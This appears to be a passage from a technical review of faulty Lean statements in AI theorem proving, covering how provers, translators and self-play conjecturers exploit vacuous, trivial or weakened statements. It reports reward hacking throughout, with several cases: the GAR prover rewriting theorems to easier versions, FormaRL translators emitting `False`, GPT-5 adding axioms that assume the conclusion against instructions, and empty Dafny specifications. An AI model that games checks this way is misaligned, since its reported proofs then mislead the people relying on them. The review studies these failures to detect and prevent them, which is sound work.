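The provers found a proof for at least one answer on 46% of the statements, and for two or more answers on 5.4%, so about 12% of the statements with a proof had proofs for more than one answer. Two language-model judges that had not been told about the multiple proofs both labelled 83.1% of these cases unfaithful. They called 17 faithful, and changed all 17 verdicts when told that two answers had passed.

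These figures are lower limits, because the test misses a worthless statement if none of the seven wrong values works or if the provers fail to find the second proof. The results also fit the pattern in the formula, where worthless statements make up more of what a prover can solve when sound problems are hard. The share of unfaithful statements among those the provers solved was highest for problems from the AIME, a hard American competition, lower for the easier AMC, and lowest for MATH-500, a general collection.

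*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found an even larger share of worthless statements among 314 machine-written statements that already had proofs. An automatic classifier labelled 22.9% of them trivial because they only equated something with itself. Another 33.4% were true facts about divisors or the existence of a number. One of these, for a problem whose answer is 129, was only that there is a number n with n > 125 and n = 129, which would be just as provable with 130 in place of 129.

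In a manual check, all 6 of the real calculations examined were faithful, but none of the 6 statements in the group about divisors and existence was. Weighting the results by group size gives an estimate that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. The estimate is rough because one person did the checking, on 45 examples in all.

The share of proved statements that are faithful can be much higher with a stronger process. For *FormalEvolve* (2026), reviewers read 132 proved machine translations of ProofNet problems and judged 93 (70%) faithful. In a separate sample of 150 translations that a language-model judge had approved, proved or not, 128 (85%) were faithful. The rate is lower among proved statements, as the formula predicts if unfaithful statements are easier to prove, but the two samples also differ in other ways.

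## How provers and translators learn to exploit them

Worthless statements make up a larger share of the statements a prover proves than of those it attempts. Expert iteration trains the prover on its successful proofs, so this affects what it learns next, even if no model searches for flaws.

### Selection without intent

In the worked example, the prover solves 40% of the sound statements and 95% of the worthless ones. The table shows what happens to each group between the collection and the training data.

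| Group | Share of the collection | Solved | Share of the solved statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 75% | 40% | 76% |
| Worthless | 10% | 95% | 24% |
| Unprovable | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The sound statements keep almost the same share. The unprovable ones drop out, and worthless ones take their place.

These figures assume that training keeps one proof per solved statement. Keeping every accepted proof makes the imbalance worse, so keeping only one per statement is a simple precaution. Suppose the 40% and 95% are success rates over eight attempts, and the statements within each group are equally hard. A single attempt then succeeds on about 6% of the sound statements and 31% of the worthless ones, so worthless statements supply about 40% of all accepted proofs.

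On a fixed collection, the worthless share shrinks as the prover improves. If the prover solved every provable statement, the share would fall to 10/85, or 12%. It can rise above its starting level only if the collection gets worse, which can happen when a model in training writes or edits the statements.

It is less clear what a prover learns from these proofs. It might learn to call automation first, because that closes many trivial goals. It might also learn to look for contradictions, for instance by substituting 0 into every hypothesis that begins "for all". Liang and colleagues' observations about overused general-purpose tactics are some evidence for the first habit, but nobody appears to have measured the second.

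Contradiction hunting is still plausible, because reinforcement learning often scores each proof relative to other attempts at the same statement, as Ji and colleagues do, so rare successes score highest. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores only +0.26, but if only one succeeds, it scores +3.87. A vacuous statement with an obvious contradiction therefore teaches the prover very little, while one with a well-hidden contradiction strongly reinforces the rare attempt that finds it. One could test this directly by training two copies of a prover, one with vacuous statements and one without, and counting how often each tries to derive False from hypotheses known to be consistent.

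### Provers that change the statement

Many provers return a complete Lean file containing both the theorem and the proof. Unless someone compares this theorem with the original, the prover can succeed by proving something easier. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a prover changed its statements during reinforcement learning.

GAR trains two models together, a fuser and a prover. The fuser combines two problems from a pool of 793,243 into a harder one, a separate model translates the result into Lean, and the prover writes 16 proofs. While reasoning, the prover sometimes changes the theorem and then proves the new version. Wang and colleagues reduced both models' rewards for this rather than banning it outright, because they thought a ban would also suppress the prover's self-correction.

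The fuser earns (1 − s)(1 − m), where s is the share of the 16 proofs that succeed and m is the share in which the prover changed the statement. If no proof succeeds, the fuser earns nothing. With four successes and no changes it earns 0.75, but if the prover changed the statement in half of its proofs, the reward falls to 0.375. The prover earns 1 for a proof of the original statement and 0.5 for a proof of a changed one. (The printed formula doesn't mention whether Lean accepted the proof, but a rejected proof presumably earns nothing.)

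Halving the reward for proving a changed statement weakens the incentive to make changes but doesn't remove it. A change still increases the expected reward whenever it more than doubles the chance of success. If a prover succeeds 10% of the time on the original and 90% on a simplified version, simplifying raises its average reward from 0.10 to 0.45.

The group scoring can also cancel the penalty. If every successful proof in a group changed the statement, these proofs earn 0.5 and the failures earn 0, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same scores as if the successes had earned 1. GAR skips statements with no successful proof, which prevents this cancellation only if a proof of a changed statement doesn't count as a success.

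To test the penalty, Wang and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with and without it. The table shows the share of statements that the prover changed at least once when there was no penalty.

| Training step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements changed in at least one of 16 proofs | 42.9% | 48.2% | 60.4% | 71.8% | 74.1% |

With the penalty, the share stayed below 40% throughout training. The prover already changed many statements before this training, and rewarding it only for accepted proofs made it do so much more often.

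The 74% refers to statements, and would correspond to about 8% of proofs if the changes were spread evenly. Wang and colleagues describe the rise as reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the intended task, and say the prover was simplifying statements. However, their measure counts every change, including any that repaired a faulty statement, and they don't report how many weakened a theorem.

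GAR as a whole raised the prover's score with 32 attempts on the miniF2F test problems from 77.9% to 80.3%, or six more problems out of 244. Further reinforcement learning on existing problems, without the fuser, gave a score of 77.5%. We can't attribute GAR's gain to the penalty, because Wang and colleagues give no benchmark score for GAR without the penalty. That score would be informative because their evaluation counts any proof with a changed statement as wrong.

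Besides faulty statements, provers can exploit faults in proof checking. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) traces a sudden rise in its prover's training pass rate to such faults.

### Translators rewarded for compiling

A translation model controls the whole statement, so a badly chosen reward can do more damage. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained translators with a reward of 1 if Lean compiled the statement and a language model judged that it matched the source, and 0 otherwise. They then removed each check in turn and tested the resulting models on ProofNet.

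| Reward | What the model learned to write | Compiled | Judged consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation only | The same irrelevant statement for every problem | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge only | Sentences copied from the problem | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |

The irrelevant statement had no hypotheses and the conclusion `False`. It compiled because `sorry` can stand in for any proof. No prover could prove it, so this translator would have filled a dataset with unprovable statements rather than provable but worthless ones. If the reward had also required a proof, the conclusion `True` would have been an equally easy shortcut.

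Training with both checks raised the ProofNet accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small programming model, from 4.0% to 26.2%, as judged by a language model. But the sample translation that Huang and colleagues print for this reward is vacuous. The source problem is to prove that a holomorphic function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. One Lean hypothesis includes the claim that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false for the set containing only 0. Another was meant to make the imaginary part constant, but states only that f(z) and f(w) have equal imaginary parts if f(z) = f(w), which is true of every function.

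Huang and colleagues checked whether their translator had learned to exploit the judge. They reviewed 100 samples from it and 100 from an existing translator not trained this way. Among statements that compiled, the judge approved 50.4% of their translator's output and the human reviewers approved 38.8%. For the other translator, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. The judge's approval rate was about 12 percentage points too high for both translators, so the review gives no sign that training had taught the model to exploit the judge. However, samples of this size could easily miss a small effect, and the judge in this comparison was a different model from the one used for most of the training.

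Even without such learning, at least 23% of the statements that the judge approved from the new translator were wrong by human standards. Repeated sampling makes such errors more common. In a separate test on ProofNet, the judge rejected 79.7% of deliberately wrong translations. At that rate, if a translator produces eight wrong versions of a problem and the judge's errors are independent, a pipeline that keeps any approved version would accept a wrong one 84% of the time. To avoid this in their evaluation, Huang and colleagues sent the judge only the first version that compiled.

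### Translators rewarded for proofs

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a prover's success to train a translator. In the first stage, the translator earned one point if its statement compiled and another if a language model approved its meaning. In the second, a prover attempted the statements that had passed both checks. For each problem, the translator then learned to prefer versions the prover had proved over versions it had failed to prove.

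This feedback works well against false translations, because a prover never proves them, but badly against worthless ones. Suppose the translator writes a sound and a worthless version of the same problem, and the prover proves the sound one 40% of the time and the worthless one 95% of the time, as in the worked example. Training favors a version only when the prover proves it and fails to prove the other. This happens for the worthless version with probability 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and for the sound one with probability 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, so the worthless version wins about 97% of the comparisons that have a winner. The only protection is the meaning check done before the statement reaches the prover.

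An example from Yu and colleagues shows what that check has to catch. The source problem gives an equation for the sum of the first n terms of a sequence and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that consecutive terms always differ by the same amount. With the names changed and a proof added, one faulty translation reads:

```lean
example (s : ℕ → ℝ)
    (hs : ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ k : ℕ, s (k + 1) = s k + c)
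    (h : ∀ k : ℕ,
      2 * (∑ j ∈ Finset.range k, s j) / k + k = 2 * s k + 1) :
    ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ k : ℕ, s (k + 1) = s k + c := hs
```

The hypothesis `hs` is identical to the conclusion, so citing it completes the proof. Yu and colleagues call this circular, but the hypotheses also contradict each other. `Finset.range k` starts at 0 and stops at k − 1, so the sum covers the wrong terms. Setting k = 1 in `h` gives s(1) = s(0), and k = 2 gives s(2) = s(1) + 1/2. The differences are 0 and 1/2, so the sequence isn't arithmetic, which contradicts `hs`.

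Without `hs` the statement would be false, so no prover could prove it. Adding the conclusion to the hypotheses made the translation provable, and a reward for proofs encourages this kind of change.

Another of their examples has `True` as its goal. The problem is about the two zeros of x − aeˣ, and the claim that should be proved appears among the hypotheses, with its direction reversed. The hypotheses also require the function to have zeros for every a, but it has none when a = 1. Yu and colleagues discard any statement whose goal is `True`.

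To test whether the prover's feedback had weakened the translations, Lean experts compared the translator's output from before and after the second stage, without knowing which was which. They judged 100 problems whose translations had passed an automatic meaning check, and were told to mark weakened statements as incorrect. The number of correct statements rose from 35 to 39 out of 50 on Chinese college entrance problems, and from 45 to 46 out of 50 on miniF2F. The average proof on the entrance problems also grew slightly longer, from 31.3 to 33.4 tactics.

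The experts' verdicts are good evidence against widespread weakening, although differences of four problems and one problem are too small to establish an improvement. The proof lengths are weaker evidence, since their averages include only statements that the prover proved and could rise simply because it had begun to solve harder ones. Even after the second stage, the experts rejected 11 of the 50 entrance-exam statements, all of which had passed the automatic check.

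Yu and colleagues attribute the benefit of the second stage to wording that is easier for provers. In one problem about factory profit, the earlier translation used an integral where simple algebra was enough, and the prover failed in all 32 attempts. It proved the later version in 28 of 32. They judge both versions faithful, so here the feedback made a statement easier to prove without removing content.

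### Models that write their own axioms

In *GAR* and *FormaRL*, rewards during training made exploitation more common. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether general-purpose models do something similar without such training. It defines formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation that makes a proof possible where a faithful one would not, whatever the model intended.

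One study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, each with a few premises in English and a conclusion to prove or disprove. Mathlib has no definitions for the people and events in these problems, so the models had to write the premises as axioms themselves. This leaves much more room for error than translating a problem about prime numbers.

In one design, models wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. In one version they chose their answer freely, in another they had to prove a specified answer or report failure, and a third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, but Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When the models chose freely, their definite answers were right 94–98% of the time. When told which answer to prove, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases.

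The hint may have had some effect. Kim and colleagues classified 124 wrong answers with the help of another language model, and 77% rested on faithful translations. Unfaithful translations accounted for 35% of the wrong answers with the hint (only 17 cases) and 16% without it (only 12).

In the other design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with an instruction to supply the proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs (12%). Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these cases. In 59, the added axioms assumed the conclusion, and in another 12 they introduced a contradiction. GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a fallback after failure, because on problems where it did so in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31).

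DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms at this stage. Its errors came earlier, in the translation. In one problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting medals won in a place with medals won at the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it still answered "Uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 gave the premise and the conclusion the same translation. Its reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial, but it answered "True".

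Comparing the axioms before and after the proving stage reveals what GPT-5 did, but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because there the axioms stayed the same. The language-model judge missed the mistranslation too. In another problem, the judge didn't flag a translation that turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six in which it had missed an error, so unfaithful translations are probably more common than their counts suggest.

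Their main result is reassuring about these two models, but it doesn't show that training on automatic rewards is safe, because neither model received a reward for compiled proofs in this experiment. The prover in *GAR* did, and the share of statements it changed rose from 43% to 74% in four training steps.

### Empty specifications for programs

Program verification has the same problem in a simpler form. In the programming language Dafny, a specification sets conditions on the code's input in a `requires` clause and on its output in an `ensures` clause, much like the hypotheses and conclusion of a theorem. The verifier checks that the code satisfies the specification.

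Every program satisfies `ensures true`, which corresponds to a theorem whose conclusion is `True`. Every program also satisfies a specification with `requires false`, because no input meets the condition. This corresponds to a vacuous theorem, whose hypotheses no values satisfy.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models to write specifications for existing programs, with a reward that builds up in stages:

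| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains usable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The program satisfies the specification | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong outputs | up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

Under these rules alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 by passing the first three stages, while a serious specification that compiles but fails verification would earn 0.20. A model that often fails verification would therefore do better by writing empty specifications. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues set the whole reward to zero for specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`.

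The last stage deals with specifications that are weak but not empty. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, the correct output for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 is 5. The tests include four wrong outputs, three for this list (14, 100 and 3) and one for an empty list. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in a nonempty list rejects the 3 but allows the other three, so its reward is 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625. Adding a requirement that the result be in the list raises the reward to 0.875.

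Both the tests and the verifier were necessary. Without the tests, the share of wrong outputs that a small model's specifications rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, that share rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs satisfied their specifications than before reinforcement learning began. In *FormaRL*'s ablations, a model rewarded for passing only one check similarly neglected the other.

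Huang and colleagues did not test the zero-reward rule separately. If the rule detects only obvious forms of trivial specifications, it may miss disguised ones such as `ensures x == x`, which would still earn 0.50, more than a serious attempt that fails verification.

### Provers as detectors of faulty statements

Developers can also use this behaviour to find flawed statements, sometimes ones that every other check missed. The contradiction in the DLMF entry on Fresnel integrals was discovered only through the finished proof, and Aristotle's easy proof of Erdős Problem 124 drew attention to the problem's weak wording.

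In a more systematic example, Kim and colleagues had the models try to prove each conclusion in one run and its negation in another. If the premises are consistent and both translations are faithful, at most one of these proofs can succeed. Both succeeded for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from FOLIO, depending on the model and the instructions. Most of this apparent cheating was due to errors in the dataset. Seven problems had contradictory premises, for example that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, and an eighth had the wrong answer recorded. With these eight removed, both proofs succeeded for at most four problems in any setting.

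The result depended on someone examining the suspicious proofs. Nobody does this in ordinary expert iteration, but the opaque-goal test could automate much of it. When the test reveals contradictory hypotheses, the developer can remove the statement and withhold the reward. The proof then helps improve the dataset without reinforcing the prover's tendency to exploit contradictions.

This would remove only some of the worthless statements. If half of the worthless statements in the worked example are vacuous and the test catches all of those, the worthless share of the solved statements would fall from 24% to 14%. The remaining worthless statements would be trivial, degenerate or weakened, and their proofs can look normal. Weakened statements are especially hard to detect this way, because a quick proof could equally mean that the original problem was easy.

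A prover's changes to a statement might also be useful evidence that the statement is faulty. If a prover adds the condition b ≠ 0 before proving a theorem, the original statement probably lacked a guard. Developers could reject the proof and send the original statement for review. Wang and colleagues' data would be good for testing this, because their prover changed more than 40% of its statements even before training began. Nobody appears to have checked how many of those statements were faulty.

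A prover is less reliable for detecting degenerate statements once the translator is rewarded for writing statements the prover can prove. Outside the training loop, a surprisingly easy proof is a reason to inspect the statement, but during training it makes the translator more likely to write similar ones, unless another check has already rejected the statement.

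## Contrived problems from self-play problem generators

In self-play, one model, the conjecturer, invents formal statements instead of translating informal ones. A prover attempts them, and Lean checks the proofs. The prover trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, as in expert iteration, while the conjecturer learns to write statements that the prover can prove only some of the time. These statements have no informal source, so they can't be unfaithful, but they can still be useless for training the prover.

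Developers turned to self-play because expert iteration stalls on hard statements. In *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a prover had solved 11.4% of Lean Workbook, translated into Isabelle. It then made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements, and only 131 succeeded, far too few to learn from. By contrast, the prover solved at least 47% of the statements its conjecturer wrote.

### STP and its filters

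In STP, which stands for Self-play Theorem Prover, one language model takes both roles. As conjecturer, it receives a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma from that proof, and it writes a related statement. As prover, it attempts each of these conjectures 32 times. Dong and Ma use a conjecture to train the conjecturer only if it passes three filters:

1. The prover succeeds at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.
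2. A successful proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received, which excludes many irrelevant conjectures.
3. The conjecture is not among the 20% with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length. Dong and Ma call this an elegancy filter, and it targets long statements with short proofs.

They then give more weight to conjectures that resemble statements the prover has not yet solved. In early runs without this weighting, the conjecturer drifted towards algebraic manipulation, even when it started from theorems in number theory.

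Over 48 rounds of STP, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It solved 28.5% of Lean Workbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier use of expert iteration. The conjectures also helped on problems outside Lean Workbook. When Dong and Ma left them out of the final training, pass@128 on the miniF2F test problems fell from 61.2% to 58.3%.

Some of the conjectures are nevertheless odd. One states that for natural numbers x and n, with n > 1, the remainder of xⁿ − 1 on division by x − 1 is at most 1. The theorem that prompted the conjecture implies that the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma acknowledge that the bound is not tight, but suggest that the conjecture may help the model connect algebra with number theory. Another sample concerns positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1, and its conclusion joins two inequalities with "and".

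The first inequality is a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4. The left side simplifies to 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, which is at least 9. The second inequality gives the same lower bound for the sum of three fractions of the form 1/(a + b + c)², with the variables in a different order each time. Each fraction equals 1, so the sum is 3. Both sums are far above 3/4, and the two inequalities have little to do with each other.

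### How a contrived statement earns the reward

Like Ji and colleagues' pass-rate filter, a reward based on difficulty excludes trivial and unprovable statements but admits vacuous ones whose contradictions are moderately hard to find. A low pass rate also doesn't show why a statement is hard. A contrived statement is one whose difficulty comes from the way it is put together and not from its mathematics. Here is an example:

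```lean
example (x y : ℝ) :
    x ^ 3 + y ^ 3 ≤ x * y ∨ x ^ 2 * y ≤ x + 1 ∨
      x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 ≥ 2 * x * y ∨ x ^ 5 ≤ y ^ 4 + x := by
  right; right; left
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

The symbol `∨` means "or", so a proof of any one of the four clauses proves the whole statement. The third is a standard inequality, equivalent to (x − y)² ≥ 0. Each of the others fails for some values of x and y. A prover that picks a clause at random and can prove the third will succeed a quarter of the time, which is just low enough to pass STP's first filter. With seven false clauses instead of three, it would succeed one time in eight. The conjecturer can therefore make a statement harder just by adding false clauses.

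A triviality filter can easily miss such a statement. `nlinarith` proves the third clause with the hint shown, but it fails on the whole statement because it does not select which clause to prove.

STP's elegancy filter removes conjectures whose statements are long relative to their proofs. This offers some protection, since extra clauses lengthen a statement without lengthening its proof. But the filter only compares conjectures with one another, so if all of them become bloated, it still removes a fifth and keeps the rest. A contrived statement can also pass if its proof is long too, for example when it joins two messy inequalities with "and". Onda and colleagues doubt that the filter fully captures mathematical elegance or relevance.

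### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that the problem becomes serious in long training runs. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, a guide that scores the quality of each conjecture. The conjecturer, prover and guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The guide receives brief extra training to write its scores in the right format, and then stays fixed.

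The aim is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target statements from Goedel-Pset. Bailey and colleagues first removed statements that two existing provers solved easily, and those whose negations one of the provers could prove. They then drew a random sample of 5,000, and GPT-5 mini removed the ones it judged unprovable. They prompted it to count statements with contradictory premises as solvable, so some targets may be vacuous.

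In each round, the conjecturer sees every unsolved target and writes one simpler statement that should help to prove it. The prover attempts each target and each conjecture eight times. If s is the share of successful attempts at a conjecture, the conjecturer's reward is the product of two scores:

- R_solve = 1 − s, or 0 if the prover never succeeds or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch.
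- R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), or 0 if this sum is negative or the complexity is 3 or 4.

The guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the conjecture has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise.

For a statement solved once in eight attempts, R_solve is 7/8, the highest possible value. If the guide gives it a relevance of 4 and a complexity of 1, with no redundant premises, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 7/8 × 6 = 5.25. The maximum reward is 7/8 × 8 = 7. Under the guide's instructions, a statement whose conclusion joins several unrelated clauses with "or" has a complexity of 3 or 4, so its reward is zero however rarely the prover solves it. Bailey and colleagues rescale the rewards in each batch to between 0 and 1 before training the conjecturer.

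The formula can reward statements that have nothing to do with the target. A tidy, nontrivial one gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 from the guide, so it can earn 7/8 × 4 = 3.5 if the prover solves it once. The guide's instructions also don't cover contradictory premises, which would not count as redundant because the proof needs them. Bailey and colleagues do not report how many of the conjectures were vacuous.

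### What happened without the guide

Bailey and colleagues tested the parts of SGS by removing some of them and estimating what share of targets each version would eventually solve. Each estimate is the upper limit of an S-shaped curve fitted to the share solved so far.

| Version | Conjecturer sees unsolved targets | Guide | Conjecturer keeps training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted limit of 67.1% |
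| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Fitted limit of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Worse than both, but better than plain reinforcement learning |
| No conditioning on targets | No | No | Yes | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

Without the guide, the statements got worse. The share of conclusions containing "or" rose above 80%, compared with under 10% among the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. With the guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' levels. Bailey and colleagues show two late conjectures for the same unsolved target. The one from full SGS adds an assumption about the order of some side lengths, which is useful because the target can be proved by considering each order in turn. The one generated without the guide is a convoluted string of alternatives.

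The guide's success in preventing conclusions with long strings of "or" is unsurprising, because its instructions explicitly penalize them. Bailey and colleagues wrote those instructions after repeatedly looking at generated problems and identifying their flaws. The number of targets solved is a better test of the guide, and by that measure its benefit is small, at 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 3,323 targets.

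Even that figure is uncertain. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve to random halves of the data, the limit varied by 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. Neither check measures how much the result would vary across repeated training runs. Full SGS was ahead at every point in training, which is evidence for the guide that doesn't depend on the fitted curve.

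### Why more solvable problems did not mean more learning

The version without the guide gave the prover far more solvable problems to train on than full SGS did, yet it solved fewer targets. Proving a long "or" statement mainly trains a prover to find the one easy clause, which few of the targets require. The version that never saw the targets also produced many suitably difficult problems, but these did not help at all. The number of conjectures solved is therefore a poor measure of progress.

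The obvious decline in the conjectures did little harm, likely for two reasons. The conjecturer began to produce many more contrived statements only after about 4 million generated proofs, when the prover had already learned a good deal from earlier conjectures. The prover also kept attempting the targets in every round, so contrived conjectures wasted computation without replacing the useful problems.

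Showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets made a bigger difference than the guide. Two versions in the table train the conjecturer without a guide and differ only in whether it is given the targets. The version with the targets clearly beat plain reinforcement learning, while the version without them did not beat it at all.

Full SGS reached a limit about 7% higher than plain reinforcement learning. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning had never solved. This second comparison favors SGS, because Bailey and colleagues chose the targets on which plain reinforcement learning had failed. A second run of plain reinforcement learning might have solved some of them too.

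Whether self-play helps also depends on how the prover is trained. With a reinforcement learning method called CISPO, the prover's attempts at a given statement became nearly identical, so it tended to solve a statement either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so the conjecturer stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone.

### Contrived theorems as a lack of diversity

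Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a graph and connect two theorems only if every prover of a given type has similar success rates on both. Their simplest conjecturer takes a random walk, moving from a known theorem to one of its neighbours. They prove that if the graph is well connected, meaning that every finite set of theorems has enough edges leading out of it, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

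That number can be misleading, because the theorems may all be minor variations on one another, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of the prover's known theorems. Imagine two separate clusters of ten theorems, in which each theorem is one step from every other theorem in its cluster. A prover with six known theorems in one cluster can reach ten theorems in one step, while a prover with three in each cluster can reach all twenty, because its known theorems are more diverse.

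For the conjecturer, they define the diversity of a collection D of training theorems as

Div(D) = 1 / Σₓ (q(x)² / π(x)).

Here q(x) is the probability of being at theorem x after a fixed number of random steps from a random member of D, and π(x) is the share of time that an endless random walk spends at x. If π is the same for all theorems, the diversity is 0.1 when q is spread evenly over a tenth of them and reaches its maximum of 1 when q is spread evenly over the whole graph.

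Their improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximize this measure. In an example with five clusters of 100 theorems, each theorem neighbours the other 99 in its cluster and one theorem in each of the other four clusters. A simple random walk leaves its cluster about 4% of the time (4/103). The improved conjecturer leaves about 80% of the time, because it gives the 99 similar neighbours about as much total weight as each of the four outside ones.

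Chen and Li present proofs but no training experiments, and say only that they believe diversity is related to the contrived theorems seen in practice. The connection is loose, because the graph records how hard theorems are for provers, not whether anyone would want to prove them. Chains of statements joined by "or", built from algebra, number theory and geometry, could lie in many different clusters, and a conjecturer that produced them all would score well on diversity. The measure is better suited to the other fault in STP's early runs, where the conjecturer kept returning to algebra.

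### Comparing the remedies

Of these remedies, only a judge of quality, such as the guide in SGS, assesses whether a statement is natural. But it penalizes only what its instructions describe, and people wrote those instructions after seeing particular faults. A conjecturer trained to write hard statements may find ways to make them hard that the instructions don't cover. Bailey and colleagues also expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kinds of intermediate problem that help will change as the prover improves.

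Freezing the conjecturer avoids the decay, since a model that doesn't train can't learn to exploit its reward. But the prover soon masters the kinds of statement a frozen conjecturer writes, which leaves few useful problems to train on. This did more damage than the decay in the SGS experiments, where a conjecturer trained without a guide still did better than a frozen one.

A frozen generator can keep producing new statements. Onda and colleagues used an untrained generator and checked each conjecture against its earlier output and Mathlib. After 15 rounds, 25 of their 40 source files were still yielding new conjectures. One file with a single theorem yielded 412 conjectures, including 108 valid ones that `aesop` could not prove. But they did not adjust the generator to a steadily improving prover, so their results don't show whether it could keep producing statements of the right difficulty.

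*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward usefulness directly. It uses the same 3,323 targets and starts from the same 7B prover, but its conjecturer works from solved targets. For each conjecture, the method computes how training on its proofs would change the prover's parameters, and how training on the original target's proof would change them. The reward is higher when the two changes are closer in direction. The conjecturer soon learned to copy, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near copies of the theorem they came from. In an earlier check, 77.5% differed only in names and spacing.

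Multiplying the reward by a novelty score, which falls to zero for an exact copy, nearly eliminated the copying. After 150 rounds the prover had solved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 when the conjecturer's reward depended only on difficulty. It reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. A reward based on novelty alone produced slightly fewer solved targets on average than the difficulty reward. Each version was run only once, so the gap between 2,031 and 2,010 could be due to chance.

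For SGS, Bailey and colleagues propose training the guide on the prover's progress, for example to give high scores to conjectures that soon lead to a solved target. This could keep the guide's scoring up to date. But *CompassPlay* also based its reward on an estimate of what would help the prover, and its conjecturer learned to earn that reward without writing anything new.

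## How well the detection checks work

Lean can verify a prover's derivation of False from a statement's hypotheses, but a language model that calls the statement vacuous may be right without giving a proof to check. The table lists the checks roughly in order of cost. The dollar figures for automatic checks are what Mei and Douglas spent per statement, and the figure for human review is what Yu and colleagues paid for FormalMATH.

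| Check | Cost per statement | What a flag establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Static patterns | Almost nothing | The text contains the pattern |
| Opaque-goal test | One more compilation of a finished proof | The hypotheses are contradictory |
| Automation calls | Up to about 80 seconds of processor time | A named tactic closes the goal |
| Proving False | A fixed number of prover attempts | The hypotheses are contradictory |
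| Language-model judge | $0.04 for a direct comparison, $0.07 for a back-translation | Nothing certain |
| Numerical sampling | $0.20 | The formula fails at a sampled point, if the conversion from Lean to numerical code is right |
| Human review | $6.89 | Nothing that Lean can verify |

### Checks that need no language model

The text patterns in *Lean-GAP* catch only blatantly empty statements. They matched 4.6% of DeepSeek-R1's declarations, while the project's language-model judge classified 20.2% of that model's files as vacuous and another 48.3% as unfaithful. For GPT-5, the patterns matched 1.9% of declarations, and the judge classified 2.2% of files as vacuous, 5.9% as unfaithful and 46.8% as only partly faithful. These comparisons are approximate because a file can hold several declarations and the judge is uncalibrated.

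By contrast, checkers that try to prove guards raise false alarms for about 40% of the operations whose guards hold.

If a listed tactic closes a goal, the goal is trivial for that list by definition, so the only open question is whether people would also call it trivial. *Beyond Correctness* tried its tactics on 24 statements and closed 6, including 2 + 2 = 4 and n ≤ n + 1. It counts the other 18 as correctly classified as nontrivial, although one of them is that n is even if and only if 2 divides n. A hand-picked set of 24 is too small to estimate an error rate.

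A proof that a statement is false or vacuous is as reliable as Lean itself. *Maestro* (2026) describes a prover that disproved 22 statements in five published benchmarks, most of them false because of formalization errors. In one Putnam problem, f is a power series whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, f(2/3) = 3/2, and the task is to show that f(1/2) is irrational. The benchmark's conclusion was `Irrational (f 1/2)`, which Lean parses as a claim about f(1)/2. Infinitely many coefficients must be 1, so the series diverges at 1. Lean assigns a divergent series the default value 0, so f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational.

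Nobody seems to have measured how many contradictory statements hypothesis rejection misses. That would require a dataset in which all the contradictory statements are already known.

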